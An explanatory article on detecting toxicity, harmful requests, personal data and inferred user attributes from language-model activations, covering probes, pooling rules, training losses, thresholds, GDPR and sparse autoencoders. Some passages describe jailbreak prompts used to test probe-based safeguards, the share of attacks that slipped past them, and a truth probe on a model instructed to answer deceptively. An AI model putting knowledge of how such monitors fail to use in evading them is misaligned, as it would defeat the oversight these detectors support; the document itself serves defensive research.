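# Detecting toxicity, writing style and personal information from the internal activations of language models

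## What does it mean to detect something from inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes a prompt, computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next, picks one, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Companies that offer chatbots built on these models have reasons to monitor conversations, because some users send abuse, some ask for help with a crime, and many type in private information such as names and addresses. The usual safeguard is a second program that reads the text and classifies it.

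Another source of evidence is the model's hidden activations, the long lists of numbers it converts a prompt into before it produces a word. A small classifier trained on these numbers can often predict whether a message is abusive, or roughly how old its writer is. Such a classifier, called an internal detector, adds little computation because the model has to produce the activations anyway. Its success is harder to interpret, because a detector that flags an insult may be using something the model has computed about the sentence, or may be indirectly detecting the insulting word.

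### From a sentence to a vector

A language model given the message "Tell that idiot Mark Ellis at 14 Mill Lane that I've got my free bus pass" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table that assigns it a vector, a fixed list of numbers, so "idiot" starts with the same vector in every sentence. A stack of layers then adds context to the vectors.

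Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how the stack works in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Each block of the stack has an attention layer followed by a small network called an MLP. Both take a token's current vector as input, and both add their result back to it:

vector after the block = vector before the block + attention output + MLP output

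This running total is called the residual stream. At any layer, it is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, and what one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. The MLP works on each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens' streams, and in models that generate text, only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at "idiot" can therefore depend on "Tell that" but not on "Mark Ellis", while the vector at the last token can depend on the whole message.

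These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers, so a 20-token message produces nearly 2,000 vectors. Whoever builds a detector has to choose a layer and a pooling rule, which turns the values for many tokens into one score for the text.

For example, suppose a model has one block and its vectors have only two numbers. The last token's vector starts as (0.5, 0.2), attention adds (1.2, −0.7), and the MLP adds (0.3, −0.5). A detector at that position receives only the sum, (2, −1).

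### The probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden activations of a model whose own weights stay fixed. The simplest and most common kind is linear. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. With weights (1.5, 0.5) and a bias of −1, the activation (2, −1) gets the score

1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. For a score of 1.5 it gives about 0.82, so a probe for toxic language would estimate an 82% probability that the message is toxic. A different message with the activation (0, 1) would score −0.5, which gives a probability of about 38%. If the alarm threshold is 50%, only the first message raises an alarm.

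To set the probe's weights, a developer runs texts already labelled toxic or harmless through the model, saves one activation for each text, and adjusts the weights until the probe's probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Real probes differ from the toy version mainly in size. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes of this logistic form on activations from the chat model Llama 2 13B. Each activation has 5,120 entries, so each probe has 5,120 weights.

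The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image recognition rather than text. The paper compares probes to thermometers because they take measurements at many points in a network without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of images. The error rate fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last block.

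Alain and Bengio explain that result by arguing that the layers make information easier to use. A layer cannot add information about the image, because it can only transform what the previous layer passed on. In their example, a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code contains everything the picture does, but nobody could read it in time to escape the lion. The same limit holds for text. An activation is computed from the prompt, so it cannot carry more information about a label than the prompt does, as Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?*. Any advantage a probe has over a program that reads the words must come from the processing the model has already done on them.

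Probes are kept simple partly because a large enough network on top of the activations could learn the task by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model underneath. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for linear probes. Two models can produce identical outputs while their final-layer vectors use different coordinates, and a sensible type of probe should not depend on which coordinates a model uses. Lee and Kondor proved that, among probe families with a limited number of adjustable parameters, only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet this requirement, and linear probes are the degree-one case.

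### Classifiers that read only the text

The main alternative to a probe is a text classifier, a separate model that judges the prompt, the response or both from the words alone. The two common kinds are fine-tuned classifiers and LLM judges. A developer makes a fine-tuned classifier by training an existing language model, often a fairly small one, further on labelled examples until it reliably outputs a label. An LLM judge is a general language model used without this extra training. The operator gives it the text and instructions ("Does this message ask for help with fraud? Answer yes or no") and uses its answer as the label.

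Neither kind of text classifier has access to the activations of the chatbot it guards. Each has to process the text again from the beginning, which takes more computation, and each is limited by how well it handles the language. But a text classifier works with any chatbot, including one whose owner releases only its output text, and an operator can change what a judge looks for by editing its instructions. A probe requires access to the model's internals and usually has to be retrained when the operator replaces the model.

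Probes and fine-tuned classifiers are technically more alike than they sound. A fine-tuned classifier also computes hidden activations, and its last step is often a linear classifier on top of them. However, fine-tuning adjusts the whole network for the task, while a probe has to use activations that the chatbot computed to predict the next token. The two approaches also seem to use partly different evidence. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared probes with fine-tuned and prompted text classifiers and found that many combinations of a probe and a text classifier did better than either alone. One combination, which used a prompted judge built on the very small model Gemma-3-1B, did much worse than the probe alone.

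### What the detectors look for

Language is toxic because of its wording, as with insults, slurs and threats. In the message about Mark Ellis, most of the toxicity comes from the word "idiot", which a list of rude words would catch.

Harmful requests differ from toxic language because the harm lies in what the writer wants to do. "Could you please help me write to my grandmother so that she sends me her bank password?" is harmful but polite. "How do I kill a Python process?" is an ordinary programming question, though it sounds violent. A detector trained on toxic language may miss the first and flag the second, so its success with toxic language is weak evidence that it can detect harmful requests.

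Writing style is how a person writes regardless of the subject, including their sentence length, punctuation and favourite words. Style is difficult to separate from subject. If one author in a data set writes about football and another about cooking, a detector can tell them apart by subject without learning anything about style.

The remaining two targets are personal data (PII) and inferred attributes, both of which concern people. Engineers commonly use "personal data" to mean details in the text that identify someone, such as the name and address in the message. An inferred attribute is something the text suggests about a person without stating it, and this message suggests that the writer is probably past retirement age. Finding the address means locating particular words, but no word in the message gives the writer's age.

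European law defines personal data to include far more than names and addresses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines it in Article 4 of *CHAPTER I General provisions* as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The legal commentary *Personal Data (Article 4(1) GDPR)* notes that this includes information that arises only from processing, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness. On that reading, an age estimated by a probe is personal data as soon as the operator can link it to an identifiable user. Article 4 also defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as health, interests or economic situation. A probe that estimates a known user's income appears to fit that definition. The GDPR's definition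 of personal data may well survive the Digital Omnibus, a proposed set of amendments to EU digital law. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported in October 2026 that the member states want to keep it.

Article 9 gives stricter protection to special categories of data by forbidding their processing unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories cover data that reveals a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. They also cover genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. They don't include age, gender, education or income, the attributes that Chen and colleagues studied.

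Ordinary facts can still fall under Article 9 if sensitive ones can be inferred from them. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in Case C-184/20 that data count as special when they are liable to reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. The law firm Matheson calls this reading broad in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. The case concerned the published names of officials' spouses, which could reveal sexual orientation, as mhc.ie's *publication of public sector workers sensitive date* explains. A free bus pass might raise the same problem, since some places issue them to disabled people as well as pensioners.

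### How to score a detector

A detector can miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones, and the standard measures weigh these two errors differently. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either of them is low.

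All four change with the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

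None of this takes account of how rare the target is, and in most services harmful prompts are rare. Consider 100,000 prompts of which 100 are harmful, and a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The detector raises 1,089 alarms, of which only 90 are correct, giving a precision of about 8% and an F1 of 0.15. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of about 99%. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because the detector is right on 99% of the 100,000 prompts, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms and raise precision to roughly 47%. For a detector that screens all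 traffic, the false positive rate matters at least as much as recall, and a high AUROC on a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to how many false alarms the detector would raise in use.

### Decodable, computed and used

Even an excellent score does not show what information the probe used. The word "idiot" enters the residual stream as a recognisable vector before the first layer runs. If most toxic examples in the training data contain such words, a probe can score well by detecting them, without any contribution from the model's further processing.

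Researchers check for this with a text baseline, a simple classifier that uses only the text. A typical one, described in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), represents each prompt by how often each word occurs, with less weight on words that appear in most prompts (TF-IDF). The same study also tried pairs of words, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length, and chose the character sequences as its baseline because they performed best. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets the rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats both a text baseline and always guessing the most common label.

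Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only the wording can change how we interpret the probe's result. Garg applied this check to published probes that separate true statements from false ones. On statements comparing two numbers, the wording classifier reached 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on them could barely improve on it. But when Garg trained the wording classifier on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, no better than chance, while the published probes reached 97%, which wording cannot explain. Garg also develops a formal scale for such comparisons, with a floor and a ceiling for every probe score. The high-stakes study likewise found that a word-frequency classifier did significantly worse than its probe.

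A probe that beats the text baseline shows that the model has made some information easier to read than it was in the words, but not that the model uses it. Layers add to the residual stream, later layers need not use what earlier ones added, and some of it may be "leftover" from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with small networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences about 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well as on networks trained with mixed tenses. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked models that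 process both images and text about one object in a picture. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered the colours and materials of the other objects almost perfectly, though the question had not mentioned them.

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and observe the effect on its output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. They ranked these features both by how strongly the probe weights them and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing shared features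 flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only by probe weight and 1% for random features. Over five repeated runs, the averages were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1%, and the order was the same in every run.

How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. An operator who wants to flag abusive messages can use a probe that reads information the model does not use, or even one that mostly detects rude words, as long as its errors are acceptable and a simpler word filter would not do as well. The claim that a chatbot treats a user as elderly is about the model's behaviour, so even a perfectly accurate probe cannot establish it without an intervention of this kind.

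## How is a detector built on hidden activations?

Besides fitting a probe's weights to labelled activations, the developer has to find the labels, choose which activations to read, decide how to combine the scores of separate tokens, and set the score above which the probe flags a text. These choices can lead two probes on the same model to classify the same prompt differently.

### Where the labels come from

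Some developers rely on specialists to choose and label training texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini, Google's main language model. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts. They also labelled "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Without such cases, a developer cannot tell whether a detector recognises attacks or merely the topic of security. The training set contained only 3,175 texts.

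Specialists' time is expensive, so many developers have a language model write the examples. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the prompts from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. The researchers then varied the prompts by translating them, enciphering them or inserting them into known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

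He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, used a similar method for the topic of chemical weapons. They combined each rule in a constitution with invented expert and amateur personas and with situations such as role-play. For every combination, a model wrote one harmful request and one harmless question on a related topic, so a detector could not infer the label from the persona or the situation.

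Synthetic examples can contain shortcuts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* used GPT-4o to write messages where a mistake could or could not cause serious harm, and found that a few telltale words distinguished the two kinds. The paper then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write messages about them in varied tones, lengths and languages. It also discarded ambiguous examples and any that a word-frequency classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

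The finished probe still relied on some shortcuts. It labelled a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but the label changed when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". GPT-4o had also labelled the test data, so a high test score partly measured agreement with GPT-4o. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that human labels mostly matched GPT-4o's.

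An existing classifier can supply labels too. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to reproduce the scores of a text classifier that they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. These scores are soft labels, meaning probabilities such as 0.8 instead of yes or no. The probe did about as well with them as with yes-or-no labels from the synthetic data. A probe trained this way also learns the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier gives the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?" a score of 0.7, the probe is trained to give it 0.7 as well.

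### Which activations to save

Saving activations takes a lot of storage. A vector of 5,120 entries takes up about 10 kilobytes at two bytes per entry, so a 1,000-token text takes up about 10 megabytes per layer. For 70,000 such texts, one layer would fill about 700 gigabytes, and a 40-layer model would fill nearly 29 terabytes. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer and recommend saving its activations to disk, which lets them test many probe designs quickly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues read every layer and found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to move them in and out of storage.

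*TRACE* (2026) describes a typical way to choose a single layer. The researchers trained a separate probe on each candidate layer, using equal numbers of harmful and safe responses. They split the responses into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating until they had tested on every part. They chose the layer with the highest average accuracy, or the earlier layer if there was a tie. When they repeated this for two of their three models with different random splits and longer texts, each chosen layer's accuracy was within 0.25 percentage points of the best, so neighbouring layers would probably have worked almost as well.

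Detectors often work well on middle layers. In the high-stakes study, accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then declined slowly, and the researchers chose layer 31 based on an earlier run. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through the model. However, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probe quality stayed high up to the final layer.

A layer may score best on texts resembling the training data only because it lets the probe rely on shortcuts in those texts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) therefore ranks layers by AUROC on subject areas that the probe was not trained on, then compares probe types and pooling rules on the top five layers. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) instead tests every combination of layer, pooling rule and penalty on large weights. This takes more training runs, but it can find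 a layer that works well only with a particular pooling rule.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) sets stricter conditions for its probes of human motives. A layer qualifies only if the probe detects the motive in descriptions of unfamiliar events and an irrelevant sentence does not change the probe's output. For the competitive motive, the probe must not detect the motive in a sentence that denies it. This check is useful because "She did not do it to beat her rival" contains nearly all the same words as the sentence it denies.

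A developer can also use all the layers instead of choosing among them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the vectors from all layers end to end and trained one linear probe on the result. They tested it on jailbreak attempts and counted an attack as successful if it drew a harmful answer without triggering the detector. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and every version with fewer layers did worse.

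Most probes read the residual stream, but a probe can also read what the attention layer or the MLP is about to add to it. He and colleagues compared these options using log-space AUROC, which covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives lower rates more weight than ordinary AUROC does. On their chemical-weapons tests, MLP outputs beat the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 percentage points across three models. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of detectors in 20 domains, found almost no difference, with an average AUROC of 0.956 for attention outputs, 0.951 for MLP outputs and 0.952 for the residual stream. The audit used one vector per text and ordinary AUROC, while He and colleagues combined all layers and focused on low false positive rates. The choice may therefore matter mainly for detectors that must raise very few false alarms.

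### From token scores to one score

In symbols, a linear probe's score for the token at position t is

sₜ = w · xₜ + b

where xₜ is the activation, w the weights and b the bias. A 1,000-token text gets 1,000 such scores to pool.

Suppose a user pastes a 1,000-token document into a chatbot, and 10 consecutive tokens in it form a harmful request. The probe scores those 10 tokens +4 and the other 990 tokens −1. The alarm threshold is 0.

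**Mean pooling** averages the scores:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here the mean score is (10 × 4 − 990 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.95, so the prompt passes because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Mean pooling remains popular because it takes few resources to train. Averaging the activations first and then scoring the average gives the same result, so the developer needs to keep only one vector per text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scoring each token separately also lets the developer colour the text by score and see which words raised the overall score.

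**Last-token pooling** uses only sₙ, the score at the end of the text. Attention can carry information from the whole text to this position, but the model was trained to gather there what it needs for the next token, which may have little to do with harm. A **suffix probe** tries to fix this. The developer appends a question, such as whether the text contains dangerous biological information, and reads the activation at the question's last token:

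score = w · x(last token of the suffix) + b

The question gives the model a reason to bring the relevant information together, and the probe always reads the same position.

**Maximum pooling** takes the highest score of any token. It gives the harmful prompt a 4 and catches it. An **exponential moving average (EMA)** is a softer alternative that updates a running score at each token:

eₜ = α × sₜ + (1 − α) × eₜ₋₁, starting from e₀ = 0

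score = the largest eₜ

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the newest token gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. They introduced this weighting because mean pooling failed on long prompts. They could apply it to a probe they had already trained with mean pooling. Over the 10 harmful tokens, the running score rises from −1 to almost 4.

The **maximum of rolling means** averages the scores in a sliding window and takes the highest average. With a window of 10 tokens,

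score = the largest value of (sₜ₋₉ + … + sₜ) / 10

The window that covers the harmful passage scores 4.

The last three rules can give different scores to the same harmless prompt. For example, a prompt might have 1,000 tokens that all score −1 except for one at +4, perhaps the word "kill" in a question about software. The maximum is then 4, the moving average peaks at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5, and the best 10-token window scores (4 − 9) / 10 = −0.5.

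| Pooling rule | Ten harmful tokens | One stray token | Result with a threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.95 | −0.995 | Misses the harmful prompt |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | Raises a false alarm |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 3.995 | 1.5 | Raises a false alarm |
| Best 10-token window | 4 | −0.5 | Correct on both |

Raising the threshold to 2 would prevent the false alarm here for the moving average, but not for the maximum. The moving average would still fail if the stray token scored +8, which would lift the running score to 3.5. The window's weakness is that its length has to suit the length of the harmful passage. At least three harmful tokens must fall within the same 10-token window before its average rises above 0. With a 40-token window, the length used in the high-stakes study, the harmful passage would score (40 − 30) / 40 = 0.25, barely enough to raise the alarm.

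### Pooling that learns where to look

The rules so far treat every token alike or pick tokens by their score. An **attention probe** has a second list of weights, q, which determines how much each token counts:

score = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / [exp(q · x₁) + … + exp(q · xₙ)]

The a values are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts q and w together, so the probe can learn, for example, to give greetings little weight even when their scores are high. The simpler softmax probe has no q and weights each token by exp(sₜ), sometimes after dividing the scores by a constant.

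Weighting helps with the example, but length is still a problem. A softmax probe would score the 1,000-token harmful prompt at about 2.0 and the prompt with the stray token at about −0.35, classifying both correctly. But if the same 10 harmful tokens were in a 100,000-token prompt, the score would fall to about −0.93, because the small weights on the 99,990 harmless tokens add up. The plain attention probe of Kramár and colleagues, trained on short prompts, likewise missed most attacks hidden in very long ones.

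Their **MultiMax** design replaces the weighted average with a maximum. A small neural network first converts each activation xₜ into a shorter vector yₜ. Several "heads", each with its own weights, then score every token, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head:

score = max(v₁ · yₜ) + max(v₂ · yₜ) + … + max(v_H · yₜ)

where each maximum runs over all the tokens. Extra harmless text cannot dilute this score, and different heads can respond to different signs of an attack. However, every additional token is another chance for one head to find a stray high score.

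The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines attention with rolling means. Within each 10-token window it computes an attention-weighted average, and it reports the highest window:

score = the largest value of (aₜ₋₉vₜ₋₉ + … + aₜvₜ) / (aₜ₋₉ + … + aₜ)

where v is a head's score for a token and a is its attention weight. The default version has 10 heads. Attention weakens the protection against stray tokens that a plain window offers. If the attention weights simply followed the scores, as in a softmax probe, the stray token at +4 would pull its window up to about 3.7 instead of −0.5. The design therefore depends on training to find attention weights that do not chase isolated spikes.

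He and colleagues address the same weakness by averaging the scores in each 16-token window and then averaging the eight highest windows. A harmful verdict therefore needs several high windows, not just one as with a maximum. In their chemical-weapons tests on Llama 3.1, this gave a log-space AUROC of 81.0%, up from 78.9% with the softmax-weighted training of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. Penalizing uneven scores within harmless conversations raised it to 81.7%. However, the windows overlap, so a single run of 23 suspicious tokens can supply all eight. He and colleagues report that long professional conversations full of technical terms still cause false alarms.

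No pooling rule is best in every study. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, last-token pooling had an average AUROC of 0.952, against 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. In the high-stakes study, last-token pooling did consistently badly, and the mean, softmax and attention probes did best. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, which covers vulnerable computer code, the search chose a maximum over tokens or over 16-token windows for all five models. The last two studies may differ because a security flaw can be confined to a few tokens, while the stakes of a conversation often depend on most of it.

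### Fitting the weights

Training needs a measure of how wrong the probe is. The usual choice is binary cross-entropy. If the probe gives a text a probability p of being harmful, then

loss = −log(p) if the text is harmful, and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless

A harmful text to which the probe assigns p = 0.82 adds 0.20 to the loss, while one assigned p = 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. The developer usually adds a penalty on large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and only a few thousand training texts can otherwise fit accidental patterns. Probes that contain a small neural network also depend on their random starting values. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data.

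This works when the detector judges a finished text. A service may instead want to stop a harmful response while the chatbot is still writing it, which requires a prediction at every token. But the labels apply only to a whole exchange (the user's prompt and the complete response).

Copying the exchange's label onto each of its tokens can give identical activations opposite labels. For example, two conversations might begin with the same explanation of how banks verify customers by phone, then continue with advice on training staff to spot fraud in one and a script for impersonating a bank in the other. The activations during the shared opening are identical because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The probe must therefore give the opening the same probability p of being harmful in both conversations. Its combined loss there is −log(p) − log(1 − p), which is lowest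 at p = 0.5. Training would push the probe to rate a harmless explanation as 50% likely to be harmful, and a detector that checks every token would then flag ordinary conversations.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this with two changes to the training. The first is sliding-window smoothing, which replaces each token's score with the average of the latest 16:

mₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅) / 16

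A single stray token can no longer produce a high score by itself. The other change is to weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

weightₜ = exp(mₜ / τ) / Σ exp(mⱼ / τ)

total loss = Σ weightₜ × lossₜ

The sums run over all positions with a full window. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

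Suppose a harmful exchange has just three smoothed scores, −3 and −3 from the harmless opening and +3 from the harmful ending. With equal weights, the average loss would be about 2.05, nearly all of it from the opening, and training would push the opening's scores up. With the softmax weights, the ending gets 99.5% of the weight and the total loss is only 0.06, so the opening can keep its low scores.

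The same weighting heavily penalizes a single high score in a harmless exchange. If the scores −3, −3 and +3 came from a harmless conversation, the +3 would be a false alarm, and the loss would be 3.03 with softmax weights, compared with 1.05 with equal weights. This suits a detector that stops a response at its first alarm, because one false alarm is enough to cut off a harmless response. The probe also cannot lower its loss by rating everything as harmless, since a harmful exchange with scores of −3 throughout would have a loss of 3.05.

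Weighting positions by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, would bring back the original problem. The confident −3 on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange would again count heavily against the probe.

In the researchers' tests on recorded jailbreaks, smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. The researchers also tried training on the highest score reached so far, but this can make training difficult because only the top-scoring position influences the weights. Their loss also did better than a version that introduced this maximum gradually.

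In use, the probe replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average, so it stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. Attention probes can also run token by token. Kramár and colleagues show that each head needs to store only its current weighted average and the logarithm of the total weight so far. When a token arrives, the head moves its average towards the new score by a fraction equal to that token's share of the updated total weight.

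### Setting the threshold

A threshold of 50% is seldom right, because training sets often contain as many harmful texts as harmless ones, while real traffic contains very few harmful ones. The probe's probabilities therefore come out too high. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead set the threshold from a tolerable rate of false alarms. They chose the score at which a detector would block 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With 10,000 such conversations, the threshold would be just below the tenth-highest score. If a detector scores a response as it is generated, the threshold applies to the highest score reached at any point. A long response has more chances to exceed the threshold, so the conversations used to set it should be as long as those the service handles.

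Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of different errors on validation data:

validation loss = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. Under these weights, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as a rise of one point in missed attacks. The weights are a policy decision. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the detectors missed too many.

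### What a probe costs to run

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate the cost of an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A text classifier built on the small model Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion operations per token, by the usual approximation of two operations per parameter. The probe needs about 21,000 times fewer operations.

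The estimate for the probe appears to use the wrong dimensions. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* lists Gemma 3 27B with 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 entries, which would mean about 667,000 operations per token. The figure for the classifier is correct, since *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the 4B model about 3.9 billion parameters without its image encoder, or 7.8 billion operations per token. The classifier would therefore need about 12,000 times as many operations as the probe. The correction makes no practical difference, because the 27B model itself needs about 54 billion operations per token and the probe adds roughly a thousandth of one percent to that.

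A linear probe on one layer of the same model needs about 11,000 operations per token, some 740,000 times fewer than the small classifier. Passing each activation through a two-layer network of width 100, as Kramár and colleagues do, takes about 1.1 million operations per token, still some 7,000 times fewer than the classifier. Suffix probes need far more computation because the large model has to process the added question. A 20-token suffix on Gemma 3 27B takes about 1.1 trillion operations, as many as the classifier needs for 135 tokens of text. That is about a seventh of what the classifier needs for a 1,000-token prompt, but more than it needs for a message of a few dozen tokens.

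## Do sparse autoencoder features detect concepts better than raw activations?

A linear probe on a large model has thousands of weights, and an operator can rarely work out from them why the probe flagged a message. The activation's entries are also hard to interpret, because a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) gives the usual explanation that a network stores more concepts than its activations have entries by letting the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo this overlap by rewriting each activation as a much longer vector with few active entries, in the hope that each entry, called an SAE feature, responds to one concept. An operator could then detect toxic language just by reading the toxicity feature.

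### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that reads one layer of a language model, whose own weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns the activation x into one number per feature:

h = W_enc x + b_enc

A sparsity rule then sets most of these numbers to zero, which leaves the feature vector f. Finally, a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the few numbers that remain:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

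Training adjusts the encoder and decoder weights to bring the rebuilt activation x̂ as close as possible to the original. One common measure of the error is

reconstruction loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² / ‖x‖²

For example, the encoder of an SAE with four features might compute the values 2.5, −1, 1 and −2 from the activation (2, −1). If the sparsity rule keeps only the largest value, the feature vector is (2.5, 0, 0, 0). If the decoder's direction for the first feature is (0.8, −0.3), this one active feature rebuilds the activation as 2.5 × (0.8, −0.3) = (2, −0.75). The loss is small, at 0.25² / (2² + 1²) = 0.0125.

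SAE designs enforce sparsity in different ways. TopK keeps the k largest values for each token, while JumpReLU keeps every value above a threshold learned in training. Older designs penalise the total size of the feature values, which also shrinks useful values, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

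An ordinary SAE is trained without labels, and its loss does not reward features for matching concepts that people would name. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that nobody knows which features a language model has, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found them. Detection offers an indirect test, because features that match real concepts should help find those concepts in text.

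### Reading one feature or training a probe on many

The simplest SAE detector is a single feature with a threshold. The developer runs labelled toxic and harmless texts through the model and the SAE, and finds the feature that best separates them. The detector then flags any text in which that feature's activation exceeds the threshold. The developer can see what the detector responds to by reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly.

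The alternative is to train a probe on many features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank features by how much their averages differ between the two classes:

differenceᵢ = | average of fᵢ over toxic texts − average of fᵢ over harmless texts |

They keep only the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences, out of as many as a million, and fit a logistic probe to them.

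SAE features cannot contain more information about a label than the activation does, so any advantage must come from how they represent that information. A probe on 16 features has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns than one on 5,000 raw activation entries, which should help if those features correspond to the right concepts.

### An SAE trained with labels

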